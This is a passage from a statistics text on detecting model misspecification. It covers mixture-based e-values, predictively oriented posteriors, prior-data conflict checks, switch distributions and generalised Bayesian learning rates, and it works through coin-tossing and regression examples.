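A sequence-level mixture of the model's elements is a better denominator. Let Q be the rival distribution, with probabilities q, and let p* be the projection of Q onto these mixtures, meaning the mixture closest to Q in KL divergence. For two tosses, p* puts weight 0.303 on the 0.9 coin and 0.697 on the 0.1 coin. The ratio q/p* is 2.67 if the two tosses differ and 0.63 if they agree. Its expectation is exactly 1 under both coins, and its expected logarithm under Q rises to 0.234 nats.

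The criterion for when mixing helps explains why this works. The set of sequence-level mixtures is convex, and p* is its closest element to Q. Therefore E_Q[p(Z)/p*(Z)] ≤ 1 for every p in the model. Written out as a sum, this is

Σ q(z) p(z)/p*(z) = E_p[q(Z)/p*(Z)] ≤ 1,

so q/p* is an e-value. It is also the best one for Q, in the sense that no other e-value has a larger expected logarithm under Q. To see this, let E be any other e-value. Since its expectation is at most 1 under every element, it is also at most 1 under the mixture p*. The product E(z) p*(z) therefore sums to at most 1, and by Jensen's inequality its code is no shorter on average than the code for Q when the data come from Q.

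An average of the elements' probabilities is never larger than their maximum, so the projection always gives an e-value at least as large as the maximum likelihood does. But the analyst has to find the projection, which depends on the rival and the sample size. With only one toss, the 0.4 coin is a mixture of the 0.1 and 0.9 coins. The log-optimal e-value is then always 1, because one toss can't distinguish the rival from a random choice between the two coins.

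### What does it cost to allow stopping at any time?

The log-optimal e-values for successive sample sizes do not necessarily form an e-process, because the projection changes with the sample size. If the analyst plans a single sample size, setting the process to zero until then solves the problem without losing any evidence at that size. The analyst does lose some evidence when aiming for good evidence at every sample size up to some limit T.

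Corenflos (2026), in *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes*, measures the loss from anytime validity as the largest shortfall in the expected logarithm, compared with the best e-value for each sample size. The analyst can keep this loss to at most ln(T+1) nats by giving each of the log-optimal e-values for sample sizes 0 to T a weight of 1/(T+1) and, at any moment, adding up the weighted e-values already available. For a million observations the bound is 13.8 nats, which could cancel the whole gain in the coin example.

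The actual penalty for being able to stop at any time can be much lower. Corenflos calculates it for a model of normal distributions with variance 1 and unknown mean, when the alternative is normal with variance s² and also has an unknown mean. If s is less than 1, the penalty grows like (1−s²) ln ln T, which is only about 2 nats for s = 0.5 and a million observations. If s is 1 or more, the penalty is at most ln s for any T. A mixture test falls in the second case, because mixing only adds spread. In the earlier example with a true variance of 4, the penalty is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

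## What changes when the mixture runs over the whole model?

Grünwald's test adds one partner at a time to the leading distribution. An analyst can instead spread weight over all the elements of the model at once. Let Q be a distribution over the parameter θ, called the mixing distribution, and let

p_Q(z) = ∫ p_θ(z) dQ(θ)

be the outcome-level mixture with these weights. If Q puts all its weight on one θ, then p_Q is an element of the model. If Q is spread out, p_Q can lie anywhere in the model's convex hull. Looking for bad misspecification then means finding the best Q and asking whether spreading it out improves the fit by more than chance would.

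### The best mixing distribution and its gradient

In 1978 Nan Laird studied the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimate, which is the Q that gives the data the highest likelihood, with no restriction on its shape. Bruce Lindsay later described the problem geometrically. Each θ assigns a likelihood to each of the n observations, and these n numbers are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The mixtures fill the convex hull of all such points, and the estimate maximises a concave function over this convex set, as *Computational information geometry* (2012) explains. The search therefore has no misleading local peaks, as with a single weight λ. Lindsay also showed that a discrete Q with finitely many components reaches the maximum, a result that *Semiparametric robust mixture of experts based on nonparametric maximum likelihood* (2026) uses for normal distributions with different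 variances. Q never needs more components than there are observations.

To check whether a given Q is the best one, the analyst computes its gradient function,

g_Q(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ p_θ(zᵢ)/p_Q(zᵢ) − 1.

The value g_Q(θ) is the rate at which the average log-likelihood rises when a little weight moves from Q to θ. *Model Building for Semiparametric Mixtures* notes that if g_Q is positive at any θ, Q is not at the maximum. Adding a component at that θ would improve the fit. If g_Q is zero or negative everywhere, no mixture fits the data better than Q. When Q puts all its weight on the best-in-model distribution, g_Q is the sample version of the slope E*[p′(Z)/p(Z)] − 1 from the two-component criterion.

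The gradient function also bounds the remaining saving. By Jensen's inequality, no mixture can save more than ln(1 + max g_Q) nats per observation over p_Q. In the earlier example of the 0.1 and 0.9 coins, with 200 1s in 500 tosses, the gradient at the 0.9 coin is 2.67 when all the weight is on the 0.1 coin. The saving is therefore at most 1.30 nats per toss, and the best mixture saves 0.311. That mixture gives the 0.9 coin weight 0.375, which makes the gradient zero at both coins. The bound is then zero, so the search can stop.

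The best-fitting Q can be spread out even when the model is correct, so a spread-out estimate alone is not evidence against the model. For example, suppose the model contains all normal distributions with variance 1, and Q puts all its weight on the sample mean. The gradient at a nearby mean is then positive if the sample variance exceeds 1 and negative if it is below 1. Under a correct model, the sample variance exceeds 1 in nearly half of all large samples, and in those samples the best-fitting Q has several components. To account for this, the analyst can test the fitted mixture on held-out data, as in universal inference, or add a penalty to the fit.

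### Averaging before or after the logarithm

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, penalise Q for moving away from the prior. Their starting point is a way of writing Bayes' rule as a minimisation, which Arnold Zellner described in 1988. With W as the prior, the standard posterior is the Q that minimises

Σᵢ ∫ −log p_θ(zᵢ) dQ(θ) + D(Q‖W).

The predictively oriented posterior is the Q that minimises

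Σᵢ −log ∫ p_θ(zᵢ) dQ(θ) + D(Q‖W).

Standard Bayes and the predictive version have the same penalty. Standard Bayes averages the elements' log losses over Q, while the predictive version averages their probabilities over Q and takes the log loss of the result.

The loss in the standard objective is smallest when all the weight is on the element with the shortest code for the data. Putting weight on any other element increases the loss by an amount that grows with n, while the penalty does not grow. The posterior therefore collapses onto the best distribution in the model, whether or not the model is right. In the predictive objective, the loss depends on how close the mixture p_Q is to the truth. Q should collapse onto a single element if that element is the best mixture, but should stay spread out however many observations arrive if the model is badly misspecified.

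The table gives the weight on the 0.9 coin after 500 tosses, starting from equal prior weights.

| Method | 200 1s (neither coin is right) | 50 1s (matching the 0.1 coin) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard posterior | below 10⁻⁹⁵ | below 10⁻³⁸¹ |
| Maximum likelihood Q | 0.375 | 0 |
| Predictively oriented posterior | 0.375 | 0.0018 |

The predictively oriented posterior collapses when the 0.1 coin is right, but far more slowly than the standard posterior. The same happens with the normal distributions of variance 1. If the sample variance equals 1, the standard deviation of Q is about n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for the standard posterior. For 10,000 observations, these are 0.1 and 0.01. The two predictive distributions are much closer, with variances of 1.01 and 1.0001.

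In some models, Q does not collapse even though the model is right. One example is the set of all coins, which is convex, with a uniform prior. The log loss of a mixture depends only on the average θ under Q. If 40 percent of the tosses are 1s, the penalty selects the Q closest to the prior among those with an average of about 0.4. Its standard deviation is 0.28, compared with 0.29 for the prior, and more data will not reduce it. An analyst who took the width of Q as evidence that the model is wrong would raise a false alarm here, although the mixture forecasts the tosses correctly. Comparing the forecasts instead of the posteriors avoids this mistake.

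McLatchie and colleagues fit a logistic regression of success on distance to 5,988 putts by professional golfers. The standard posterior concentrates around a single curve, while the predictively oriented posterior stays spread out. Part of this spread could arise even if the model is correct, because a mixture of logistic curves with different intercepts is nearly another logistic curve.

### What does the theory guarantee?

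McLatchie and colleagues allow other losses in place of the log loss, provided that the true distribution has the smallest expected loss. They compare the predictively oriented posterior with the standard kind of posterior for the same loss, and their main theorem covers three situations:

- If the model is right, the predictively oriented forecasts are worse by at most an amount of order (log n)/√n for bounded losses.
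- If some mixture is closer to the truth than every element, the predictively oriented forecasts are strictly better once n is large enough, and they approach the best mixture.
- If some mixture equals the truth, as with the two coins, the forecasts converge to the truth.

When some mixture equals the truth, the forecasts are also calibrated in the long run, so for the log loss a set with predicted probability 95 percent contains about 95 percent of new outcomes. McLatchie and colleagues prove that Q converges in this case, and their experiments suggest that it also converges in others. If the best mixture differs from the truth, the forecasts will generally be miscalibrated.

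One of their experiments uses a regression whose second coefficient is 2 or −2, chosen at random for each observation, so the true distribution is an even mixture of two regressions. The predictively oriented posterior found both, while the usual posterior fitted only one. In another version, the coefficients were fixed but the noise had heavy tails. McLatchie and colleagues call that misspecification trivial, since the coefficients keep their meaning. It is still bad misspecification when measured by code length, because the noise has three times the variance the model assumes, and mixing adds spread that helps compress the data.

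The theorem has limits as a basis for a test. It holds for sufficiently large n, but gives no threshold, and it needs extra conditions to apply to the log loss because that loss is unbounded. The theorem also gives the data a total weight of about √n relative to the penalty. The objective above gives them weight n, so the theorem does not directly cover that objective.

### Comparing two posteriors as a test

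Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, turn the contrast between the two posteriors into a test for regression models. They use the log loss with weight n, to match standard Bayes. To measure how far apart the forecasts are, they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For distributions P and R it is

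MMD²(P, R) = E k(Y, Y′) + E k(V, V′) − 2 E k(Y, V),

where Y and Y′ are independent draws from P, V and V′ are independent draws from R, and k measures similarity, falling from 1 toward 0 as two outcomes move apart. The test statistic T is the average of MMD² between the two predictive distributions over the observed values of x.

Under a correct model T should be small, but how small depends on the model, the prior and the sample size. Liu and colleagues find the threshold with a parametric bootstrap:

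1. Compute both posteriors from the data, and from them the value of T.
2. Take the mean of the standard posterior, θₙ, as a stand-in for the true parameter.
3. Simulate new responses at the same values of x from the model with parameter θₙ.
4. Recompute both posteriors and T for the simulated data, and repeat many times.
5. Reject the model at the 5 percent level if the real T exceeds 95 percent of the simulated ones.

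In the December 2025 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues treated this as a diagnostic and did not prove its error rate. In the October 2026 revision, they prove that the false alarm rate approaches the chosen level for models that are linear in their parameters. The proof must account for the simulations using θₙ instead of the true parameter. In a linear model, changing the parameter shifts every response by a known amount. Shifting the data this way has the same effect on T as moving the prior in the opposite direction. If the prior is smooth enough, moving it a little changes both posteriors only a little, so the thresholds for θₙ and for the true parameter are nearly equal.

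The smoothness condition requires the log prior density to have a bounded slope. A Student t prior satisfies this condition, but a normal prior doesn't, because its log density falls ever more steeply in the tails. The similarity measure k must be bounded and depend only on the difference between two outcomes. Liu and colleagues also assume that T, multiplied by some growing factor rₙ, has a limiting distribution, and that √rₙ times the error in θₙ goes to zero.

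This last assumption is hard to satisfy. In the model of normal distributions with variance 1, the two predictive variances differ by order 1/√n, so T is of order 1/n and rₙ has to be n. The error of the sample mean is also of order 1/√n, so √n times that error does not go to zero. The test may still have the right error rate in this model, because the proof does not account for the prior's fading influence as data accumulate. There is no proof for nonlinear models, and the test does not have the finite-sample guarantee of an e-value for any model.

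### What the simulations found

Liu and colleagues tried the test on three regressions with known noise variance, each with data that matched the model and with misspecified data. The first model was the curve θx². In its misspecified data, the coefficient varied between observations, with mean 5 and standard deviation 3, so a mixture over θ was the true model. The second was a straight line, and its misspecified data came from a curve with an extra 2x² term. The third was an S-shaped curve, and its misspecified data were points scattered uniformly over two squares.

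In each misspecified case, the real T was far out in the tail of the simulated values. The predictively oriented forecasts were also visibly wider than the standard ones in these cases, but similar in width when the model was correct. Multiplying the relative weight of the penalty by factors between 1/8 and 8 did not change any conclusion.

Liu and colleagues varied the sample size from 100 to 10,000 for the S-shaped curve. The simulated values of T shrank as the sample grew, but the real T stayed about the same, so the misspecification became easier to detect. More parameters made detection harder. When they fitted the function sin(1/x), which oscillates faster and faster near zero, with sums of 5, 20 and 50 sine waves, the real T moved closer to the simulated values as the number of waves rose, though the test still rejected the model with 50 waves.

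These results show that the test can work, but not how often it does. Estimating an error rate or power requires running the whole test on many data sets and counting the rejections. Liu and colleagues instead compare the T of an individual data set with its simulated values, and give no rejection rates.

The known noise variance also makes detection easier. In the straight-line example, leaving out the curved term adds 5.7 to the squared error on average, while the model allows for a noise variance of only 0.64. The data are far more spread out than any element of the model, which is when mixing helps most. A model with a free noise variance could absorb much of the excess.

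The test does not detect benign misspecification. Suppose the model assumes a variance of 1 but the true variance is 1/4. With 10,000 observations, the predictively oriented posterior has a standard deviation of 0.0115 and the standard posterior 0.01. The two posteriors are much closer together than they would be if the model were right, so T is smaller than expected from the bootstrap, and the test almost never rejects.

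### Misplaced sensors in a seismic survey

In seismic travel time tomography, geophysicists use the times when waves reach a set of sensors to estimate how fast the waves travel through each part of the ground. Each evaluation of the model requires solving a differential equation. With 100 bootstrap repetitions, the test needs 202 posteriors. Liu and colleagues considered that impractical for this problem, so they compared the two posteriors by eye.

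The example was synthetic and two-dimensional. Waves travelled at 1 km/s inside a disc and 2 km/s outside it. Each of 16 sensors in turn emitted a wave, which gave 256 travel times with about 2 percent noise. The model divided the area into a 21 by 21 grid, with a uniform prior between 0.5 and 3 km/s for the speed in each cell. In the misspecified version, the model assumed the wrong sensor positions. Earthquake studies have a similar problem when the estimated location of an earthquake is inaccurate.

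The two methods gave almost identical maps of the posterior mean and standard deviation when the positions were correct, but clearly different maps when the positions were wrong. Near the sensors, standard Bayes was more overconfident than the predictively oriented posterior. In the central region, however, standard Bayes had the larger standard deviation, which Liu and colleagues call curious. Checking only whether the predictively oriented posterior was wider would have missed that difference.

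The comparison takes about twice as much computation as the standard posterior alone. But without a bootstrap there is no threshold, so the analyst has to judge how large a difference matters. The example contains only one kind of error, and Liu and colleagues chose its size. With real data, the wave equation is an approximation, so the maps could differ somewhat even if every sensor were in the right place. The analyst also can't tell from a difference between the maps which part of the model is wrong, a problem that Liu and colleagues leave for future work.

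### Why the computation is harder

Standard methods for drawing samples from a posterior need its density up to a constant factor. For the predictively oriented posterior, that density satisfies

q(θ) ∝ w(θ) exp(n g_Q(θ)),

where w is the prior density and g_Q is the gradient function again. Since Q appears on both sides, nobody can evaluate the density at a single θ without already knowing the whole distribution. Nor is there a simple rule for updating Q when a new observation arrives.

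Liu and colleagues approximate Q by a set of parameter values, called particles, which move in small steps. For the standard posterior, each observation pulls every particle in the direction that raises that observation's log-likelihood, while another term keeps the particles apart. For the predictively oriented posterior, they multiply each pull by p_θ(zᵢ)/p_Q(zᵢ), which takes a one-line change to existing code. The observations that a particle explains better than the mixture does then pull it most strongly, so different particles can come to fit different parts of the data.

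Their proof that the particles converge requires conditions that linear regression does not generally satisfy, and it does not cover two of their three main simulations. In *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) derive an approximation whose density can be evaluated point by point, which makes it possible to use standard sampling methods.

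### Weights for a few candidates

An analyst with only a few candidate models can avoid most of this computation. Kamary, Mengersen and colleagues (2014), in *Testing hypotheses via a mixture estimation model*, replace the choice between two models with the estimation of a weight α in the mixture

α p₁(z) + (1−α) p₂(z).

If one of the models is right, α is formally 0 or 1. *The expected demise of the Bayes factor* (2015) describes the approach as an alternative to the Bayes factor, the ratio of the two models' marginal likelihoods. The analyst estimates α with ordinary methods for mixtures, without having to compute the marginal likelihoods. The models can also share parameters, such as a mean or a scale, and these can have improper priors, whose total weight is infinite.

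The mixture weight can also show that both models are wrong. After 200 1s in 500 tosses, the Bayes factor favours the 0.1 coin over the 0.9 coin by more than 10⁹⁵ to 1. With a uniform prior on the weight of the 0.9 coin, the posterior for that weight has mean 0.375 and standard deviation 0.027, well away from both 0 and 1.

Predictive stacking, which Yuling Yao and colleagues developed for Bayesian models in 2018, estimates such weights from held-out forecasts. The analyst forecasts each observation with every model, fitted to all the other observations, and chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and so on that maximise

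Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ pₖ(zᵢ | all other observations).

The two coins have nothing to fit, so stacking also gives the 0.9 coin a weight of 0.375. In larger models, the held-out forecasts protect against rewarding overfitting, and the gradient function shows whether adding another model to the mixture would help.

Stacking weights can mislead as a diagnostic. If two models make nearly the same forecasts, the data hardly determine how to divide the weight between them. A wrong model can also get some weight by chance, as happens when an analyst fits λ for two coins, one of which is right. With few observations, a simple wrong model may forecast better than a correct one whose many coefficients are still uncertain. Stacking can then rightly give the simple model a large weight, even though the correct model is among the candidates.

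## Does a large gain condemn the model or the prior?

A correct model with a poor prior can need more bits to encode the data than a wrong model. A Bayesian forecast depends on both a model and a prior, and a bad choice of either makes the code longer. To find out which choice was bad, the analyst has to compare the rival's code length with both the marginal likelihood and the maximum likelihood.

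### The prior's share and the model's share

Let p_W(z) be the marginal likelihood of the data under the prior W, m(z) the model's maximum likelihood, and q(z) the probability under the rival. As an average over the model's elements, p_W(z) can't exceed m(z). The rival's gain over the marginal likelihood is the sum of two terms:

ln(q(z)/p_W(z)) = ln(m(z)/p_W(z)) + ln(q(z)/m(z)).

The term ln(m(z)/p_W(z)) is never negative, and it measures how many nats the analyst loses by averaging over the prior instead of picking the best element with hindsight. The term ln(q(z)/m(z)) does not depend on the prior, so if it is still large after correcting for any search, the gain is evidence against the model under every prior. If it is zero or negative, the rival beats the marginal likelihood but not the best element, and the prior alone may explain the gain.

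For example, suppose the model includes every possible coin bias, and the analyst is fairly sure that the coin is close to fair. A Beta(50,50) prior expresses this belief, with a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 0.05. It has the same effect on forecasts as adding 50 heads and 50 tails to the counts. The coin then lands heads 90 times in 100 tosses. The tosses take 53.1 nats to encode under this prior, 35.1 under a uniform prior, and 32.5 under the best-fitting coin.

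The uniform prior saves 18.0 nats over the Beta(50,50) prior. If the coin's bias came from the Beta(50,50) distribution, a saving this large would have a probability of at most 1 in 67 million. But the uniform prior's code is only 2.6 nats longer than the code that uses the maximum likelihood bias, so there is no evidence against the model. A coin with a bias near 0.9 explains the count well, and the Beta(50,50) prior gave such coins almost no weight.

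The ratio of the two marginal likelihoods, a Bayes factor, is 67 million. As Polson and colleagues point out, a Bayes factor is an e-value only under the distribution that the model and prior define together. Being an e-value against every element of the model is a stricter requirement, and this Bayes factor doesn't meet it because the model includes the 0.9 coin, for which 90 heads in 100 is a typical result.

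Only the order of heads and tails can be evidence against this model. *All Models Are False* quotes the statistician David Cox on splitting the information in the data into one part for estimating parameters and another for criticising the model. For a coin, the number of heads contains all the information about the bias. Given that number, every order is equally probable whatever the bias, so we can use the order only to test the assumption that the tosses are independent and the bias is constant.

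Suppose all 90 heads come first, followed by the 10 tails. A rival code lets each toss depend on the one before, with uniform priors on the two transition probabilities. It encodes this sequence in 12.0 nats, 20.5 fewer than the best coin, so the e-value against the model is about 800 million, whatever prior the model uses. If each tail instead stands alone between heads, the same rival takes 36.8 nats, 4.3 more than the best coin.

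### Does the gain keep growing?

A bad prior and a bad model also differ in how the gain changes with more data. The table assumes that 90 percent of the tosses are heads in each sample.

| Tosses | Beta(50,50) prior (nats) | Uniform prior (nats) | Best coin (nats) | Gain of the uniform prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 53.1 | 35.1 | 32.5 | 18.0 |
| 1,000 | 369.6 | 328.8 | 325.1 | 40.8 |

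The gain levels off near 48 nats because the data eventually outweigh the prior. When the model is badly misspecified, as in the two-coin example, the gain keeps growing in proportion to the sample size.

This distinction is less reliable in very large models. In the supplementary material of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen explain that a prior can put so little weight near the best distribution that the loss grows in proportion to n. The posterior may then never concentrate near that distribution, even if the model is correct. The analyst needs a different prior in this case, because lowering the learning rate does not solve the problem.

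### Checking for prior-data conflict

George Box's *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) divides a Bayesian analysis into a predictive part for criticism and a posterior part for estimation. The predictive part compares the data with the distribution that the model and prior together gave for them in advance. Bailey and Box argued in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (1980) that the posterior is appropriate only if this comparison does not discredit the model.

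Box's check tests the model and prior together. Evans and Moshonov (2006) separate them in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*. They say a model fails if the data are surprising under all of its distributions. If the model passes, there may still be a prior-data conflict, where the prior puts most of its weight on distributions under which the data are surprising. The analyst should check the model first, because looking for a conflict makes no sense if the model is wrong.

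Evans and Moshonov check the prior using a minimal sufficient statistic T, the most compact summary of the data that keeps all the information about the parameters. For a coin, T is the number of heads. They prove that once T is known, the distribution of the remaining data does not depend on the prior. The P-value is the probability, under the model and prior, of a value of T no more probable than the observed one.

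In one of their examples, the prior is Beta(5,20), which puts most of its weight on biases below 1/2. Nine heads in 10 tosses give a P-value of 0.0001, which indicates a conflict, while one head gives 0.74. A uniform prior always gives a P-value of 1 because it makes every number of heads equally probable.

For coins, this P-value is exactly the probability that switching to a uniform prior would save at least as many nats as it did. The uniform prior gives every number of heads the same probability, so the less probable a count is under the analyst's prior, the more nats the switch saves. For 90 heads in 100 tosses and the Beta(50,50) prior, the P-value is about 4 in 10 billion, well below the bound of 1 in 67 million.

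The result can depend on how the analyst planned the experiment. If the analyst tosses a coin until the kth head and sees s tails, a uniform prior gives a P-value of k/(s+k). With k = 1 and s = 99, that is 0.01, although the posterior is the same as for one head in a planned 100 tosses. Evans and Moshonov explain that the uniform prior gives weight to biases near zero, while this design makes sense only if heads are possible. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) reports that the P-value can also change with the choice of minimal sufficient statistic, and cites a corrected version by Evans and Jang.

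With more data, a wrong prior affects the estimate less, but its conflict with the data is no harder to detect from the P-value. With the Beta(50,50) prior and 90 percent heads, the posterior mean of the bias is 0.70 after 100 tosses and 0.86 after 1,000. If the conflict matters, *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) suggests trying successively weaker priors until it disappears.

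### Insurance against a bad prior

An analyst can also prepare for a conflict. Suppose the prior had been a sequence-level mixture with 99 percent of its weight on Beta(50,50) and 1 percent on the uniform distribution. Its code length can never exceed that of the Beta(50,50) prior alone by more than −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats. On the data with 90 heads, the mixture needs 39.7 nats, which is 13.4 fewer than Beta(50,50) alone. The posterior weight of the Beta(50,50) part falls to about 1.5 in a million, and the estimate of the bias rises from 0.70 to 0.89.

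In 2014, Schmidli and colleagues proposed mixtures of this kind for clinical trials. Trials often borrow information from the control groups of earlier trials so that fewer new patients need to receive a placebo. This is risky because the new patients may differ from the old ones. A robust mixture prior combines the historical information with a weak prior, so that the historical part loses influence if the new data contradict it.

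Suppose the earlier trials suggest a placebo response rate of about 25 percent, expressed as a Beta(25,75) prior, and the analyst mixes this with a uniform prior that gets 10 percent of the weight. If 5 of 20 new placebo patients respond, the uniform prior's weight falls to about 3 percent, and the analyst keeps nearly all the historical information. If 12 respond, its weight rises to about 74 percent, and the estimated response rate is 52 percent, compared with 31 percent under the historical prior alone. With so few patients, the result also depends on the initial weight the analyst chooses.

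### When changing models midway gives the shortest code

Using a single prior over several models means assuming that one of them will predict best throughout. In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2011) show how much this assumption can worsen compression. They encoded *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* one character at a time with two Markov chains. The first-order chain predicts each character from the one before it, and the second-order chain uses the previous two. The book has 84 distinct symbols, so the chains have 6,972 and 585,648 free parameters.

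With uniform priors on the parameters, the first-order chain was about 7,200 bits ahead after 26,000 characters. The second-order chain then predicted better and caught up at about 58,000 characters, so it must have saved about 7,200 bits in between. Standard Bayesian averaging still gave more weight to the first-order chain throughout that stretch, because the posterior depends on total code length and not on recent performance.

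The switch distribution avoids this delay by putting a prior on strategies that can change from one predictor to another. If s is a strategy, π(s) its prior weight and q_s its forecasts, then

p_sw(zⁿ) = Σ π(s) q_s(zⁿ).

The switch distribution is a sequence-level mixture, so it can't beat all of its components. But its components include strategies that start with one chain and finish with the other, so it can beat both chains. Under the prior that van Erven and colleagues used, specifying a single change at character 26,000 takes about 33 bits. Strategies that never change have half the prior weight, so the switch distribution is never more than one bit worse than Bayesian averaging.

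In an earlier version of the paper, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) found a saving of about 40,000 bits on *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. Under the Bayesian average of the two chains, a saving this large has a probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, so either the models or the priors must be wrong. The fact that English text is not a Markov chain doesn't show that the models caused the gain.

Murray, in *Discussion on the paper*, blamed the prior. He noted that the second-order chain starts out behind even when a second-order chain generated the text, so the model is correct. The uniform prior treats each pair of preceding characters separately, so what the chain learns about the characters that follow one pair does not help it predict those that follow another. Murray ran a smoothed version, which also draws on shorter contexts, on *Alice*. It beat both chains after the first few characters,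 and it beat the switch distribution by about 50,000 bits over the part of the book that van Erven and colleagues plotted.

Murray's result fits the division of the gain into two terms. The switch distribution would have to beat the best-fitting second-order chain to count against all such chains, but the published comparison uses only marginal likelihoods. In the 2008 paper, van Erven and colleagues agreed that analysts should use better models and priors if they have them. But they replied that correct priors may be impossible to obtain in practice, and that an analyst in a hurry can still use imperfect models well by switching between them.

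Switching can also produce a gain when the source stays the same. A larger model needs more data to learn its parameters, so the best predictor can change as data accumulate. Van Erven and colleagues give an example in which the larger model is correct. One model fixes the mean of a normal distribution at 0 and the other estimates it. If the true mean is 0.1 and the variance is 1, the larger model starts predicting better at about 100 observations, but Bayesian averaging favours it only after about 650. Switching could save only about 2 nats in this case, far less than in the text examples.

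### Dependence and drift

The guarantee for mixture tests under benign misspecification assumes independent observations from a single source. If this assumption fails, a mixture can gain even though every distribution in the model is right for part of the data. Suppose the model contains only the 0.1 and 0.9 coins. Someone tosses the 0.1 coin 50 times and gets 5 heads, then tosses the 0.9 coin 50 times and gets 45.

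Encoding the whole sequence takes 120.4 nats with either coin alone and 69.3 with a mixture that averages the two coins' probabilities equally at each toss. The mixture's gain of 51.1 nats is far more than the penalty for the search, and correctly shows that no single coin produced all the tosses. But adding a fair coin to the model would be the wrong repair, because a code that changes coins halfway takes only 32.5 nats, plus about 5 to specify the order of the coins and the time of the change.

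Even the right kind of rival may not show why the model is wrong. For the sequence of 90 heads followed by 10 tails, a code that allows one change of bias at an unknown time takes 11.4 nats, and the code that lets each toss depend on the one before takes 12.0. Both give overwhelming evidence against independent tosses with a constant bias, but the difference of 0.6 nats is too small to tell whether the bias changed or each toss depends on the one before.

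### What does it mean if no rival gains?

A null result is weak evidence that a model is correct. The misspecification may be benign, as when the model assumes too large a variance. Or the analyst may have tried the wrong rivals, such as outcome-level mixtures of coins when the tosses depend on one another. The gradient function can rule out mixtures that the search did not cover, but not other kinds of rival. If the analyst measured the gain against the maximum likelihood, the result does not test the prior.

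The sample may also be too small. For the two-coin model, the fee and the 5 percent threshold together come to 9.0 nats for 100 tosses, so the test is likely to detect a mixture only if it saves more than about 0.09 nats per toss. For 10,000 tosses, they come to 13.6 nats, and a saving of 0.0014 nats per toss is enough. Reporting this limit with a null result shows how large an error the test could have missed.

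With a very large sample, by contrast, even a small error can produce a large gain. A net gain of 30 nats over a million observations is overwhelming evidence of an error, but it is only 0.00003 nats per observation. Evans and Moshonov note that a model can still be good enough for its purpose when a large sample reveals a small deviation.

### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check can find errors that mixing misses. The analyst fits the model, simulates new data sets from the posterior predictive distribution, and compares a statistic of the real data with its simulated values. Suppose the model assumes a variance of 1, but 100 observations have a variance of 1/4. No mixture would show a gain, but the simulated variances will be close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the check exposes the error.

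The check depends on the choice of statistic. Suppose a sequence has 90 heads followed by 10 tails. Under a uniform prior, the number of heads looks normal, but the number of changes between heads and tails does not, because the simulated sequences average about 19 and the real one has only one. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior* (2016) warns that results for casually chosen statistics can be hard to compare across problems. A mixture test needs a rival model but no such statistic, and by the no-hypercompression inequality, its net gain has the same meaning in every problem.

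Posterior predictive checks also use the data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it. With the Beta(50,50) prior and 90 heads in 100 tosses, the posterior has already moved toward the data and gives 90 or more heads a probability of about 4 in 100,000. The forecast made before the tosses gave the same result a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Liu and colleagues describe P-values that reuse the data this way as conservative and list several remedies, including calibration by simulation and testing on held-out data.

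The statistician Andrew Gelman does not consider low power of this kind a problem. In an abstract published in *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), he says it reflects an aspect of the data that the model fits almost automatically. This view is reasonable if the analyst wants to know whether the fitted model describes the data. It is less helpful for judging the prior, because fitting can hide a conflict that was obvious before fitting.

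## Does lowering the learning rate repair the damage?

An analyst who has rejected a model may still have to use it, for lack of a better one. One remedy keeps the model and the prior but reduces the influence of the data. The learner raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before combining it with the prior W. The result is the generalised posterior

W(θ | zⁿ, η) ∝ W(θ) p(zⁿ | θ)^η.

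At η = 1 this is the standard posterior, and at η = 0 it is the prior, so the learner learns nothing from the data. For a coin with a uniform prior, η = 1/4 makes 40 heads in 100 tosses count as 10 heads in 25. The estimated bias hardly changes, but the posterior is about twice as wide.

Lowering the learning rate η can stop a posterior from overfitting, and it has done so very effectively in regression simulations. It helps less with the width of intervals unless the analyst chooses η for that purpose, and it doesn't correct the model's description of the noise.

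### Standard Bayes on a different model

Grünwald and van Ommen explain why a small enough η works by showing that the generalised posterior is also a standard posterior for another model. Let p* be the true distribution and q the best-in-model distribution. For each element p_θ of the original model, the new model has an element

p*(z) × (p_θ(z)/q(z))^η.

For θ to define a distribution, these values must sum to at most 1 over all outcomes z. The sum is E*[(p_θ(Z)/q(Z))^η], so this requirement is the condition that defines the critical learning rate. If the sum is below 1, the missing probability goes to an extra outcome that never occurs.

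The new model contains the truth, because the ratio is 1 when p_θ is q, which leaves p* itself. Applying Bayes' rule to the new model gives each θ a weight proportional to

W(θ) × ∏ᵢ p*(zᵢ) (p_θ(zᵢ)/q(zᵢ))^η.

The factors p*(zᵢ) and q(zᵢ)^η are the same for every θ, so they cancel when the weights are scaled to sum to 1, leaving the generalised posterior. The learner can therefore compute this posterior without knowing p* or q, and the convergence theorems for correct models apply.

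In the example, the true coin lands 1 with probability 0.4, and the model has two coins that land 1 with probability 0.1 and 0.9. The 0.1 coin is the best element, so its reweighted version is the true coin. The table shows what happens to the 0.9 coin.

| η | Reweighted value for a 1 | Reweighted value for a 0 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 0.07 | 3.67 |
| 0.185 (critical) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
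| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.98 |

At η = 1 the values do not form a distribution, so the argument fails. At the critical rate the learner is in effect choosing between a 0.4 coin and a 0.6 coin, one of which is the true coin. These two are much harder to tell apart than the original coins, so a low rate slows learning.

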